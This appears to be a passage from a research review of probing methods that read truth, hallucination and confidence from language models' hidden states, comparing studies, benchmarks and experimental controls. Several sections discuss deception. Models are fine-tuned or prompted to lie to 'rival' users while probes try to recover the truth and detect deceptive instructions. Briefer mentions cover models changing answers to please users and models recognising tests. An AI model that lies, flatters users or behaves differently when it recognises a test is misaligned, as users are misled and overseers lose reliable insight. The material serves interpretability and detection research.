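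Studies disagree on how well probes can detect hallucinations from the hidden states of the model that wrote the response. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.57 for linear probes on Mistral-7B-Instruct's responses in RAGTruth, and concludes that the model doesn't know when it is hallucinating. But Rathmayr and colleagues cite scores of 0.80 and 0.81 for two earlier methods that probed Llama models' hidden states on the models' own responses.

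Overfitting could explain some of the gap. The Mistral probes used 16,384 numbers from four layers for each case, and responses from only one model. Rathmayr and colleagues found that a probe on all 5,120 dimensions of their largest observer ranked its training responses almost perfectly but scored only 0.801 on the test set. Reducing the states to 512 dimensions raised the test score to 0.894. Stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, worked about as well. The tasks also differ, since the Mistral probes detect unsupported tokens while Rathmayr and colleagues judge whole responses.

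Results on other benchmarks are mixed too. Without further training, the observer probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's question-answering items but only 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries. Answer length may have raised the question-answering scores, because HaluEval's fabricated answers are much longer than its correct ones. On RAGTruth's question-answering task, classifying answers by length alone gave an AUROC of 0.712.

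Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, take a different approach that doesn't require a trained probe. For each token of the answer, they calculate:

hallucination score = λI − (1 − λ)E

E measures how much the probabilities for the next token change when random documents replace the retrieved ones, so a high value suggests that the model is using the retrieved documents. I is higher when the model settles on its next token only in late layers, which the paper interprets as relying more on stored knowledge. The weight λ balances the two. The method scored above 0.9 AUROC on HalluRAG, another benchmark for answers based on documents. But it assumes that the documents are correct and sufficient, so an answer based on a false document would receive a low hallucination score.

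### Detecting wrong answers with and without documents

Comparing detection with and without documents is difficult because the labels often change. For example, Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.877 for PRISM with Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA and 0.603 on RAGTruth. The TriviaQA labels are based on whether an answer is correct, while the RAGTruth labels are based on whether a document supports it, so the drop doesn't show that documents weaken the signal.

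Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) provide a better comparison in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3.5-9B answer the same questions with and without supporting passages, and judged whether each answer was correct. They trained separate probes for the two conditions on three datasets of multi-step questions: MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. They tested the probes on new questions from these datasets and on three other datasets.

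The table compares a version of Azaria and Mitchell's probe with a simple classifier that uses only the words of the question, the answer and any passage.

| Test questions | Probe AUROC, no documents | Probe AUROC, with documents | Text AUROC, no documents | Text AUROC, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step datasets | 0.795 | 0.892 | 0.785 | 0.901 |
| PopQA | 0.889 | 0.924 | 0.774 | 0.863 |
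| Natural Questions | 0.785 | 0.847 | 0.676 | 0.819 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.883 | 0.643 | 0.807 |

The probe did better with documents in every row, but the text classifier improved more. On Natural Questions, the probe's advantage over the classifier shrank from 0.109 to 0.028. Documents seem to make wrong answers easier to detect partly because a detector can compare the answer with the passage, which doesn't require a stronger truth signal in the model.

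The gain on the multi-step questions also depends on how the three datasets are combined. With documents, the model got 49% of MuSiQue questions wrong, but 7% of HotpotQA and 11% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions. A probe that only recognised which dataset a question came from would therefore reach an AUROC of about 0.77, compared with 0.63 without documents. Within single datasets, the probe's score rose from 0.758 to 0.819 on MuSiQue and from 0.768 to 0.925 on 2WikiMultihopQA, but fell from 0.778 to 0.726 on HotpotQA.

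These tests used passages supplied with the datasets. When Liu and colleagues searched Wikipedia for passages instead, the same probes scored 0.813 on PopQA, 0.770 on Natural Questions and 0.910 on TriviaQA. Only the TriviaQA score was higher than without documents. The comparison is approximate because this test used fewer questions and kept those with disputed labels, but it suggests that the improvement depends on the quality of the documents.

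Methods designed to detect unfaithful answers did much worse at detecting wrong ones. On the multi-step questions, *LUMINA*'s method scored 0.596. ReDeEP, an earlier method that also compares a model's use of documents with its use of stored knowledge, scored about 0.66. These methods can miss a wrong answer even when the document is correct, since a model may copy the wrong name or date from it. About a third of the wrong answers to these questions appeared word for word in the passage.

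Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in attention patterns, which their detector combined with hidden states and token probabilities. They removed the attention information and looked at the cases where this changed the detector's verdict. On the multi-step questions, the verdict with attention was right in 81% of these cases, but in only 11% of those where the answer was wrong but appeared in the passage. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the verdict with attention was never right for such answers.

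## Control experiments: did the representation change or only the measurement?

Liu and colleagues' probes got better at detecting wrong answers when the prompt included documents, but a classifier that used only the text improved even more. A change in probe score therefore doesn't prove a change in how clearly hidden states separate true answers from false ones.

Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.95 with one prompt and 0.60 with another. The second prompt may have changed the hidden states so that truth is harder to read from them. If the researchers trained a new probe for the second prompt, that probe may have learned a different feature even though the hidden states still distinguish true from false. The original probe could also have scored 0.95 by detecting something that usually accompanies truth, such as the wording of an answer, and failed once the prompt broke that association.

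### True answers and prescribed answers

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) uses a simple game to show how a probe can confuse truth with the answer a prompt calls for. The prompt states a fact, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite.

| User | True value | Prescribed answer |
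|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

The model answers with one of two letters. Each prompt assigns the letters to the values at random, so a probe can't predict the answer just from the letter the model is about to output. The probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

On ally trials, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same, so training a probe to predict either one uses the same labels and produces the same probe. Testing that probe on new ally trials can't show which of the two it measures.

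On rival trials, the two labels are opposites, so whenever the probe ranks a pair of trials correctly for truth, it ranks them wrongly for the prescribed answer. With ties counted as half:

AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

For example, suppose two rival trials with a true value of 1 score 0.2 and 0.4, and two with a true value of 0 score 0.3 and 0.9. The trial with a true value of 1 scores higher in only one of the four possible pairs (0.4 against 0.3), so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer. The two AUROCs always sum to one, but the labels alone don't determine which is higher.

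Jayabahu compared probes trained only on ally trials with probes trained on both ally and rival trials. The table shows their AUROC for truth on rival trials at the last layer.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on ally trials | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuned (average of three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed by prompt | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
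| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed by prompt | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.006 means that the probe ranks the rival trials almost perfectly by their true value, but in reverse, as a probe for the prescribed answer would. The low score therefore does not show that the model has hidden or lost the truth. Training on both kinds of trial makes the true label differ from the prescribed one, and the resulting probe ranks every rival trial correctly.

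The Llama and Mistral models in the table gave all rivals the same answer, whatever the true value, and their ally-trained probes did not reverse. This would fit a probe that follows the answer the model is about to give instead of the prescribed one, but Jayabahu doesn't report the comparison that would show which answer the probe follows. The game's results also can't confirm that this ambiguity caused the opposite-day reversal in Lampinen and colleagues' study.

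The probes trained on both kinds of trial also had more data (700 examples against about 350), and Jayabahu did not repeat the comparison with equal numbers. Some of the improvement could come from the extra examples, although more ally trials would not have made the two labels differ.

A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the true value, so the probe may be reading a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to infer the value from the lengths of two queues and a rule for comparing them. A probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and later rose to 1.000, whereas it could read a stated value by layer 4. This delay is evidence against simple copying, but no model deceived rivals reliably in the harder version, so it did not reproduce the contrast between 0.006 and 1.000.

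### Frozen and refitted probes on the same trials

Jayabahu also tested Llama-3.1-8B with 15 system prompts, without changing the model's parameters. The mildest prompt asked the model to consider whether it was wise to tell a rival the value, and the strictest told it to lie to rivals every time. Jayabahu trained a probe on ally trials under one reference prompt and applied it, frozen, to the other 14. For comparison, Jayabahu also trained a new probe on the ally trials of each prompt.

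On rival trials, the frozen probe had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000, while the refitted probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The frozen probe's scores show no reversal in the model's representation of truth, although the refitted scores alone would suggest that some prompts cause one.

The gap between the refitted and frozen probes was largest under the strictest prompt. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Both used the same hidden states, so the difference must come from the probes. Many boundaries classify the ally trials perfectly, and retraining can find one that ranks the rival trials correctly or in reverse. The model's behaviour doesn't explain the refitted probe's low score, because another prompt led to almost the same rate of false answers to rivals (80.3%, compared with 80.5%)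 and its refitted probe scored 0.998.

A frozen probe can also mislead. Jayabahu took probes trained on stated values and applied them unchanged to the version where the model had to infer the value. In a fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24.

Neither kind of probe directly measures how much the hidden states changed. To do that, Jayabahu ran the same 400 trials under every prompt and calculated the relative distance from the reference prompt:

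relative distance = |x − x(ref)| / |x(ref)|

At layer 4, the average distance was 0.075 for both allies and rivals. At layer 32, it was 0.240 for allies and 0.361 for rivals, and the distance for rivals was larger under all 14 prompts. The prompts therefore changed the hidden states, especially on trials where the instruction about rivals applied, but the frozen probe still ranked those trials well. Collecting the reference states a second time gave a distance of exactly zero, although rounding should have caused small differences. The experiment therefore has no reliable estimate of noise, which makes the smallest distances less certain.

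### Typos, word order and translation

Changes that should preserve a statement's meaning can also make its truth harder to read from a model's internal signals. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements from four datasets and tested ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. They added typos and stray punctuation, changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses the truth label.

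Haller and colleagues trained and tested a linear probe and a small neural network separately on each altered dataset. Because they refitted the probes each time, a drop in AUROC can't come from applying an old truth direction to new text. As a third method, they asked the model to judge each statement and used the probability it gave to "correct". They used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar the altered text was, and fitted a line relating AUROC to average perplexity.

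On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, all three methods started at an AUROC of at least 0.96 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and got worse as perplexity rose. The slope was −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the neural probe and −0.64 for the model's own judgment. The neural probe's slope on MMLU was −1.76. The decline was about as steep on questions that the model normally answered correctly, so missing knowledge doesn't explain it.

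The slopes are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size. The paper calls them standardized, but with one predictor a fully standardized slope is a correlation, which can't be below −1. At least one of the reported slopes is, so they must be on a different scale. The slopes also vary greatly between models. On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, the neural probe's slope was −1.53 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and −0.07 for Gemma-3-4B. None of the Gemma model's slopes on the four datasets is larger than its reported margin of error, so the decline isn't clear in every model.

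Haller and colleagues conclude that models' representations of truth depend on superficial similarity to their training data. Some of the decline may have simpler causes. Their typos consist of one to five character edits at random positions, and a single edit to a name or an atomic number can change what the statement claims. They also chose which layer to examine using the original statements, so truth might have remained readable at another layer.

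Negation did not change the AUROC of either refitted probe in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but Bao and colleagues found that frozen probes trained on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones. This suggests that such failures come more from the frozen probe than from a loss of information in the hidden states.

### Answers written by the model

Researchers can also make false statements more plausible, so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting improbable text. Azaria and Mitchell's data includes the false statement that tantalum's chemical symbol is Cs. Servedio and colleagues used each model's probabilities to choose a more plausible error, such as Tm. The resulting false statements often had lower perplexity than the true ones.

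At layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, accuracy on the original statements was 83%. A probe trained on the original statements was 74% accurate on the new ones, and a probe trained on the new ones reached 77%. Improbable wording may account for part of the original result, but most of the signal remained without it. Probes trained on the new statements were 93% accurate on cities but 63% accurate on animals.

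The probes did much worse on answers that the models wrote themselves. Servedio and colleagues sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and had GPT-4o mini judge them against the reference answer. They kept questions for which about half the answers were correct. For one of these, Llama 2 7B answered both "Guinevere was married to Arthur" and "Lancelot was married to Guinevere". They trained probes on questions from 13 quiz sources and tested them on a fourteenth, repeating this until each source had been the test once. The best average accuracy was 59% for Llama 2 7B and 58% for OPT-6.7b, compared with about 50% for guessing.

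This design prevents a probe from succeeding by recognising hard questions, because each question has both right and wrong answers. But it keeps only questions that the model answers inconsistently, so the 59% may not apply to answers that a model gives consistently, whether right or wrong. GPT-4o mini's mistakes could also have lowered the measured accuracy.

### A single mean shift

Lee and colleagues examined in more detail what a successful probe detects in matched pairs, testing Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA and two sets of dialogues. They calculated the mean shift, which is the difference between the two class averages.

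| Information available to the classifier | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along the mean shift only | 0.834 |
| All dimensions, ordinary logistic regression | 0.928 |
| All dimensions, logistic regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| All dimensions except the mean shift | 0.499 |

A single line thus gives 78% of the ordinary logistic regression's improvement over chance, though it accounts for less than 3% of the variance in the hidden states. We can infer little from the drop to 0.499, because it would happen with any two classes. Removing the mean shift gives both classes the same average in the training data, so the best logistic regression assigns every case the same score. A neural network provides better evidence that the boundary is simple, because its AUROC differed from that of the penalized logistic regression by at most 0.002 for every model and dataset.

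The mean shift could still reflect surface cues. Lee and colleagues found that answer length alone had an AUROC of only 0.511 to 0.610, but a check on length would miss negation, the main surface cue in TruthfulQA. Namjoo and colleagues' six surface features had a combined AUROC of 0.715, which fell by only 0.005 without word count. Even all six features scored far below the probe, which reached about 0.94 on TruthfulQA. Lee and colleagues also report that changing Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states along the mean shift affected how truthfully it answered, which suggests that the direction doesn't only reflect wording.

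The mean shift pointed in very different directions across datasets, with an average cosine similarity of 0.12. The similarity was 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories. Lee and colleagues argue that each dataset contains different kinds of hallucination, which produce different directions. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the two halves of TruthfulQA also share a format that the dialogues lack.

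In a small test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the mean shift from ready-made TruthfulQA answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on 817 answers that the model wrote itself. The mean shift calculated from these new answers was almost at right angles to the original (cosine −0.095). Because the probe was frozen, the AUROC shows only that the original direction didn't transfer. The hidden states may still have contained information about the new answers. Servedio and colleagues retrained their probes on self-written answers and still found only a weak signal.

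Even a probe that passes checks for wording may measure something other than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?* (2026) finds that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge. Fabrications with no basis in that knowledge formed separate clusters, but false answers based on misleading associations largely overlapped with correct ones. A probe that detects recall could therefore appear to detect truth until a prompt led the model to give more false answers based on misleading associations.

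Cues in the data can also make one detector look better than others. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) attributes most of a leading detector's performance on RAGTruth to a spurious correlation in the dataset. Once this correlation was controlled for, the detector did no better than linear probes, and all the methods tested were close to random on new kinds of data.

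### Controls for comparing prompts

Prompts should have the same length, preferably in tokens, because a longer prompt also moves the token that the probe reads to a later position. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), a study of whether models recognise tests, shows one way to match lengths. The test prompts had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the ordinary prompts. The researchers divided the test prompts into 30 length ranges and drew equal numbers of ordinary prompts from each, which left 1,076 of each kind.

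Two of Jayabahu's system prompts had 178 characters each, so character count can't explain why the refitted probe scored 1.000 with one and 0.471 with the other. The prompts may still have differed in number of tokens. The frozen probe scored 1.000 and 0.989 with the same two prompts.

A control prompt with irrelevant text shows the effect of adding any words at all. Poulis and colleagues used this control to show that even a nonsense sentence followed by "Answer:" rotates the truth direction. An ordinary but irrelevant sentence is also a useful control, because Haller and colleagues' results suggest that unusual text can make truth harder to detect in the model's internal signals.

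Researchers should score frozen and refitted probes on the same test cases. Compared with the original prompt, the results can then narrow down the explanation:

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The original direction still separates true from false |
| Worse | Unchanged | The separation remains, but in another direction |
| Unchanged | Worse | The refitted probe learned a different feature or had too little data |
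| Worse | Worse | Truth is harder to read at this layer, or the prompt removed a cue that both probes used |

These explanations assume that truth and the expected answer differ in some training or test cases. If they never differed, both probes could keep their scores by tracking the expected answer instead of truth.

Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe's score depends on a real association between the labels and the hidden states. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) randomly reassigns the training labels but leaves the hidden states and test labels unchanged. The probe should then perform at chance, as it did in Lee and colleagues' experiments (0.500 ± 0.003). Lee and colleagues cite this result as evidence against surface cues, but a probe that detected only answer length would also fall to chance, because shuffling also breaks the association between labels and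 length. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* therefore adds a classifier that uses only short character sequences from the text. If this classifier improves as much as the probe under a new prompt, the hidden states may not be the source of the gain.

Finally, the test set should include templates that were not in the training data. In one of Jayabahu's tests, a probe detected whether a prompt contained an instruction to deceive. Its AUROC was 0.989 to 1.000 when the test cases shared trials and wordings with the training data, but 0.66 to 0.95 when both were new. Part of the drop may come from the smaller training set, which had 1,260 cases instead of 2,100. The probe for inferred values generalized better. After training on two templates, it scored 0.93 to 0.98 on two others from layer 28 on, although all four required the same kind of comparison.

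## From separation to the model's uncertainty

Suppose that an experiment includes these controls and still finds that a new prompt moves the hidden states of true and fabricated answers further apart. It is tempting to conclude that the prompt has made the model more certain. The argument has two premises:

1. The prompt or reference text increases the separation between true and fabricated answers.
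2. Separation reflects how confident the model is in its answers.

Duan and colleagues assumed a link of this kind in their experiment with encouraging and discouraging prompts.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. Suppose a model gives an average probability of 80% to its true answers and 60% to its false ones, and a new prompt lowers the average for false answers to 30%. The gap between true and false answers grows from 20 to 50 percentage points, but if half the answers are true, the model's average confidence falls from 70% to 55%.

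Separation describes a group of answers that researchers have labelled true or false, whereas uncertainty concerns a single answer whose label is unknown. A probe's score for that answer is an estimate based on the labelled examples it was trained on. The model's certainty is how strongly its probabilities favour one answer over the others. A probe can give a low score to an answer the model assigns 99% probability, for example because the model often gets that kind of question wrong.

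### A shift that AUROC can't detect

A logistic regression probe converts its weighted sum z, called a logit, into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose that adding a text to the prompt raises the probe's logit by 1 for every answer, true or false. The distance between the average logits of the two classes stays the same. The ranking of the answers also stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change. But an answer that the probe scored at 50% now gets 73%. The table compares this case with one in which the text doubles every logit.

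| Score before | After adding 1 to the logit | After doubling the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 1% |
| 50% | 73% | 50% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% |

Doubling the logits also leaves the AUROC unchanged, even though it doubles the distance between the class averages.

Whether the new scores are wrong depends on how accurate the answers are. Adding 1 to a logit multiplies the probe's predicted odds that an answer is right by e, or about 2.7. If the text helped the model enough to raise the true odds by the same factor, a previously calibrated probe would stay calibrated. If the text was irrelevant and the answers were no better, the probe would now be overconfident. A sample of answers labelled under the new prompt can distinguish these two cases, but the AUROC and the distance between averages can't.

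### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) studied errors that models make on questions they can normally answer. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 each question six times, after three example questions with answers. They counted a question as known if the model answered it correctly all six times, which each model did for about two thirds of the TriviaQA questions and a third of the Natural Questions. They then asked the known questions again with new prompts. Some demanded accuracy or imitated ordinary requests, while others gave the model a persona or described a student who only needs to pass a test.

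With the new prompts, the models got 4% to 14% of the known questions wrong. Llama normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate" it answered "Arctic fox". The instructions may not be the main cause of these errors, because the new prompts also contained one example question instead of three. The error rate varied little with the kind of prompt, ranging from 3.7% to 4.2% for Gemma on TriviaQA.

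Simhi and colleagues measured the models' certainty using the probability of the answer's first token, the difference in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cutoff that best separated correct answers from errors. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on questions whose answers the models knew counted as certain, depending on the model, dataset and measure. Instruction tuning raised the probabilities of the most confident errors. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned model's errors had one of at least 0.9.

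These confident errors don't seem to be random. For Mistral on Natural Questions, the errors that counted as certain under two different prompts overlapped by 41% on average, compared with 14% for equally large random sets of errors.

The researchers also checked whether the models had stored the answers to the questions counted as known. They steered the models with the difference between average activations for right and wrong answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions that the models had got wrong all six times. The gap supports the distinction between the two groups, although steering left most errors in both uncorrected.

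Confident errors also help test whether probes measure only certainty, since a probe that did would miss them. Detection methods based on certainty performed much worse on these errors than on errors in general, partly because confident errors are by definition those with high certainty. A linear probe on layer 15 performed only slightly worse on them, so the hidden states must contain some information about these errors that the certainty measures miss.

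### Answers that researchers can decode but the model doesn't give

A model's hidden states can also favour the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions from PopQA. For each failure, in which another word ranked above the first token of the right answer, they checked whether the middle layers favoured the right token over up to eight wrong answers of the same type, such as other cities for a question about a birthplace.

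Passing the hidden states of these layers directly through the model's output step ranked the right token first in 23% to 42% of failures. A trained probe ranked it first in 27% to 31%. A control probe, trained with randomly chosen answers marked as correct, did so in only 10% to 15%, close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine candidates. But the result depends on the method. The direct output step, the trained probe and a third method, a corrected version of the output step, agreed that the answer was decodable in only 10% to 16% of failures.

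Which answer the model gives depends on a margin:

margin = z(right token) − z(strongest alternative)

Here z is the token's logit at the model's output. Suppose a prompt raises the right token's logit from 2 to 4 and the alternative's from 3 to 6. The margin falls from −1 to −2. If these were the only two options, the probability of the right answer would fall from 27% to 12%. The model would become more certain of the wrong answer even though the right token's logit had doubled.

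The format of the prompt can change the margin. For each model, Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 questions that it answered correctly with one format or instruction line and incorrectly with another. They copied the last token's hidden state, about three quarters of the way through the layers, from the successful run into the failing run. The correct answer's first token then ranked first in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the copied state came from a different question. The model had the same parameters, and therefore the same stored knowledge, in both runs, but the prompt changed how strongly the fact influenced the output.

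Decodable right answers were no closer to being given than those that could not be decoded. The researchers compared failures with similar margins and raised the support for the right token to the level typical of successful answers. The share of failures this corrected was 7 to 16 percentage points lower when the right token was decodable than when it was not. They warn against treating a decodable answer as something the model believes, since later layers may suppress or redirect the information.

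### Probe scores and the model's own confidence

Separation partly reflects confidence. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found that controlling for output confidence removes an average of 60.3% of the signal in activation probes across 14 models. How much remains depends on the model's architecture and training. When a prompt increases separation, much of the increase could therefore come from a change in output confidence, but we can't tell how much from the probe score alone.

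Researchers noticed early on that probes and direct questions can disagree. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the two in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. On two of the three datasets, it was rare for the probe to be confidently right while the model's answer was confidently wrong. In most disagreements, either the probe or the model was uncertain. Confident conflicts should be common if the model is lying, as some earlier work had described it, by saying that a statement is true when it "knows" that the statement is false.

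The probes were more accurate than the models' answers, by less than one percentage point for GPT-J on yes/no search questions (BoolQ) and by more than 20 on factual claims (CREAK). They were also better calibrated. When a calibrated method gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. GPT-J's probes were close to calibrated on all three datasets, but its direct answers were reasonably well calibrated only on science questions.

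Probes' better calibration comes partly from how researchers train them. Fitting a standard logistic regression adjusts its constant term until its average predicted probability on the training data equals the share of true examples. The models received no such training in this comparison. When Liu, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on labelled answers, its direct answers were 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points more accurate than the probe's on two datasets, and 1.7 points less accurate on the third. A probe's good calibration therefore doesn't show that the model has a better estimate of its own uncertainty than it expresses. The calibration also isn't guaranteed to hold when the prompt changes.

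Later claims that hidden states contain more information than the output also depend on what the hidden states are compared with. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used fifty labelled questions to find the average difference between hidden states for correct and wrong answers. Scoring individual answers along this direction gave an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability the model gave to the answer's text. But the probability score used no labelled examples, and it also reflects how common an answer's wording is.

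The gains are smaller against stronger baselines, such as the one in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. A high probe score can also be misleading. In that paper, the probe did better on questions about whether identifiers exist than on multiple-choice questions, but it added less to the information already in the output. The paper also found that knowing which identifier a question was about was enough for an AUROC of 0.983 with the Qwen model.

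*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes with baselines that use features of the prompt, including the category of the question. Hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by only 2.4 percentage points overall, and made it 2.5 points worse among obscure questions. Both differences are smaller than the variation between test runs. The paper gives a reason to expect this result. A model's own computation determines whether it refuses or makes up an answer, so its hidden states must contain that information. Whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and the model may not represent it at all.

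Another result from Armstrong and colleagues shows that a large change in hidden states can carry little information about truth. They calculated the average change from a question with no answer to the same question with a correct answer. This change was much more consistent across questions than the difference between correct and wrong answers, but it mostly reflected the presence of an answer. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, choosing the option furthest along this direction gave the right answer to 28% of science questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Using the direction from wrong to correct answers gave the right answer to 67%.

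### Changes in the probe and in the model

A probe's classifications can change even when the model stays the same. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) collected hidden states from 16 models for true statements, false statements and statements that are neither. The last group included statements about invented entities, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates," and statements from well-known fiction, such as that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. The researchers trained a probe to separate true statements from all others, then relabelled the statements about invented entities as true and retrained the probe on the same hidden states.

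Relabelling the invented statements as true reversed up to 40% of the probe's truth judgments, while relabelling the fictional ones reversed at most 8.2%. Dies and colleagues conclude that truth representations are less stable for unfamiliar content. The number of relabelled statements may also matter. The word definitions, where the 40% occurred, included 3,500 invented statements, 2,469 true ones and only 2,448 fictional ones, so relabelling the invented statements meant that most of the examples labelled true were nonsense. The model's hidden states were identical in both of the probe's training runs, so the reversals can't reflect a change in the model's certainty.

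A truth direction may also have little influence on the model's answer. Ying and colleagues found both general and specialised truth directions in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested whether moving hidden states along them changes the model's answers. Moving them along specialised directions made the model more confident in correct answers relative to wrong ones. Moving them along the general direction, which separated true from false across all their datasets, slightly worsened performance. A prompt could therefore increase separation along a general direction without making the model more confident in its correct answers.

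Training a model as an assistant changes these relationships too. Probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 at detecting answers that the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had changed to please a user, compared with 0.62 for the chat version. A probe score can therefore mean different things in two versions of the same model, even when the prompt is the same.

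### Uncertainty estimates with retrieved documents

Reference text is a harder case, because a document can change both the answer and the model's confidence in it. Relevant documents usually increase confidence. Yeh and Li tested this on questions that their three models answered correctly both with and without a document. Their measure of confidence, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, was significantly higher with the document in 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The increase was significant in all six combinations with TriviaQA and StrategyQA, but in none with Natural Questions.

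The test was one-tailed, so it could detect only increases in confidence. For Llama 4 Scout on Natural Questions, the result was t = −2.85, which a two-tailed test would probably count as a significant decrease. Still, the increases occurred in the same models whose hidden states moved only slightly after a relevant document, so a small shift before the answer is compatible with a clear gain in confidence.

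Irrelevant documents can also lower measured uncertainty. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, tested seven uncertainty scores on Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral-7B, sampling ten answers to each question. The table shows two of the scores. Predictive entropy is the average negative log-probability of the sampled answers.

| Model and score (PopQA) | No document | Irrelevant document | Relevant document |
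|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, predictive entropy | 1.29 | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| Llama 2, semantic entropy | 4.86 | 4.37 | 3.19 |
| Mistral, predictive entropy | 1.51 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Mistral, semantic entropy | 5.66 | 3.73 | 3.26 |

All seven scores fell significantly in both models, whether the document was relevant or irrelevant. In Mistral, a score based on how similar the sampled answers were fell from 4.18 to 1.08 with either kind of document.

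When an irrelevant document left Llama 2's answer unchanged, most of the scores rose slightly. On PopQA, semantic entropy rose from 3.90 to 4.32 for these questions, although it fell on average across all questions. The overall fall must therefore come from questions where the document changed the answer. Refusals may explain this, since Yeh and Li often observed them after irrelevant documents. If the model responds all ten times that the document doesn't contain the answer, the samples have nearly the same meaning, so their semantic entropy is low.

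Uncertainty also fell when it should have risen. When Llama 2 answered a PopQA question correctly without a document but incorrectly with one, every uncertainty score was lower on average for the wrong answer, although not all of these decreases were significant. With documents from a keyword search, semantic entropy fell from 4.15 to 3.55.

In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how deliberately misleading passages affect the confidence that models state in words. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Llama-8B a passage with the correct answer, alone or with two others. When the two additional passages supported a wrong answer, stated confidence stayed about the same. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose by 32% for the Llama model and 35% for the distilled one. Additional passages that were irrelevant, or related but unhelpful, raised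 the models' confidence and made that confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

Misleading text did not change the models' stated confidence, although it should have lowered it. The comparison always included the correct passage, so it can't show how confident the models would be with misleading text alone. It also added two passages to the correct one, so some of the increase in confidence with unhelpful passages may come from having more text.

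*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that calibration got worse when all ten documents were unhelpful but became very good when one was helpful, although models were then underconfident on most kinds of question. Adding ten more unhelpful documents made no significant difference. These results for mixed documents are more favourable than those in *NOVA*, which suggests that the amount of unhelpful text doesn't determine calibration by itself. However, the studies also used different models and measures of confidence.

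How a model's uncertainty should change depends on how far one trusts the document. Soudani and colleagues assume that the document is correct, so a model that keeps its answer when the document contradicts it should become less certain. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that nobody can tell whether the document or the model's stored knowledge is right, so the model should keep the answer and confidence it would have had without the document. The first rule makes more sense when the document is a reliable encyclopedia, while the second protects better against planted falsehoods.

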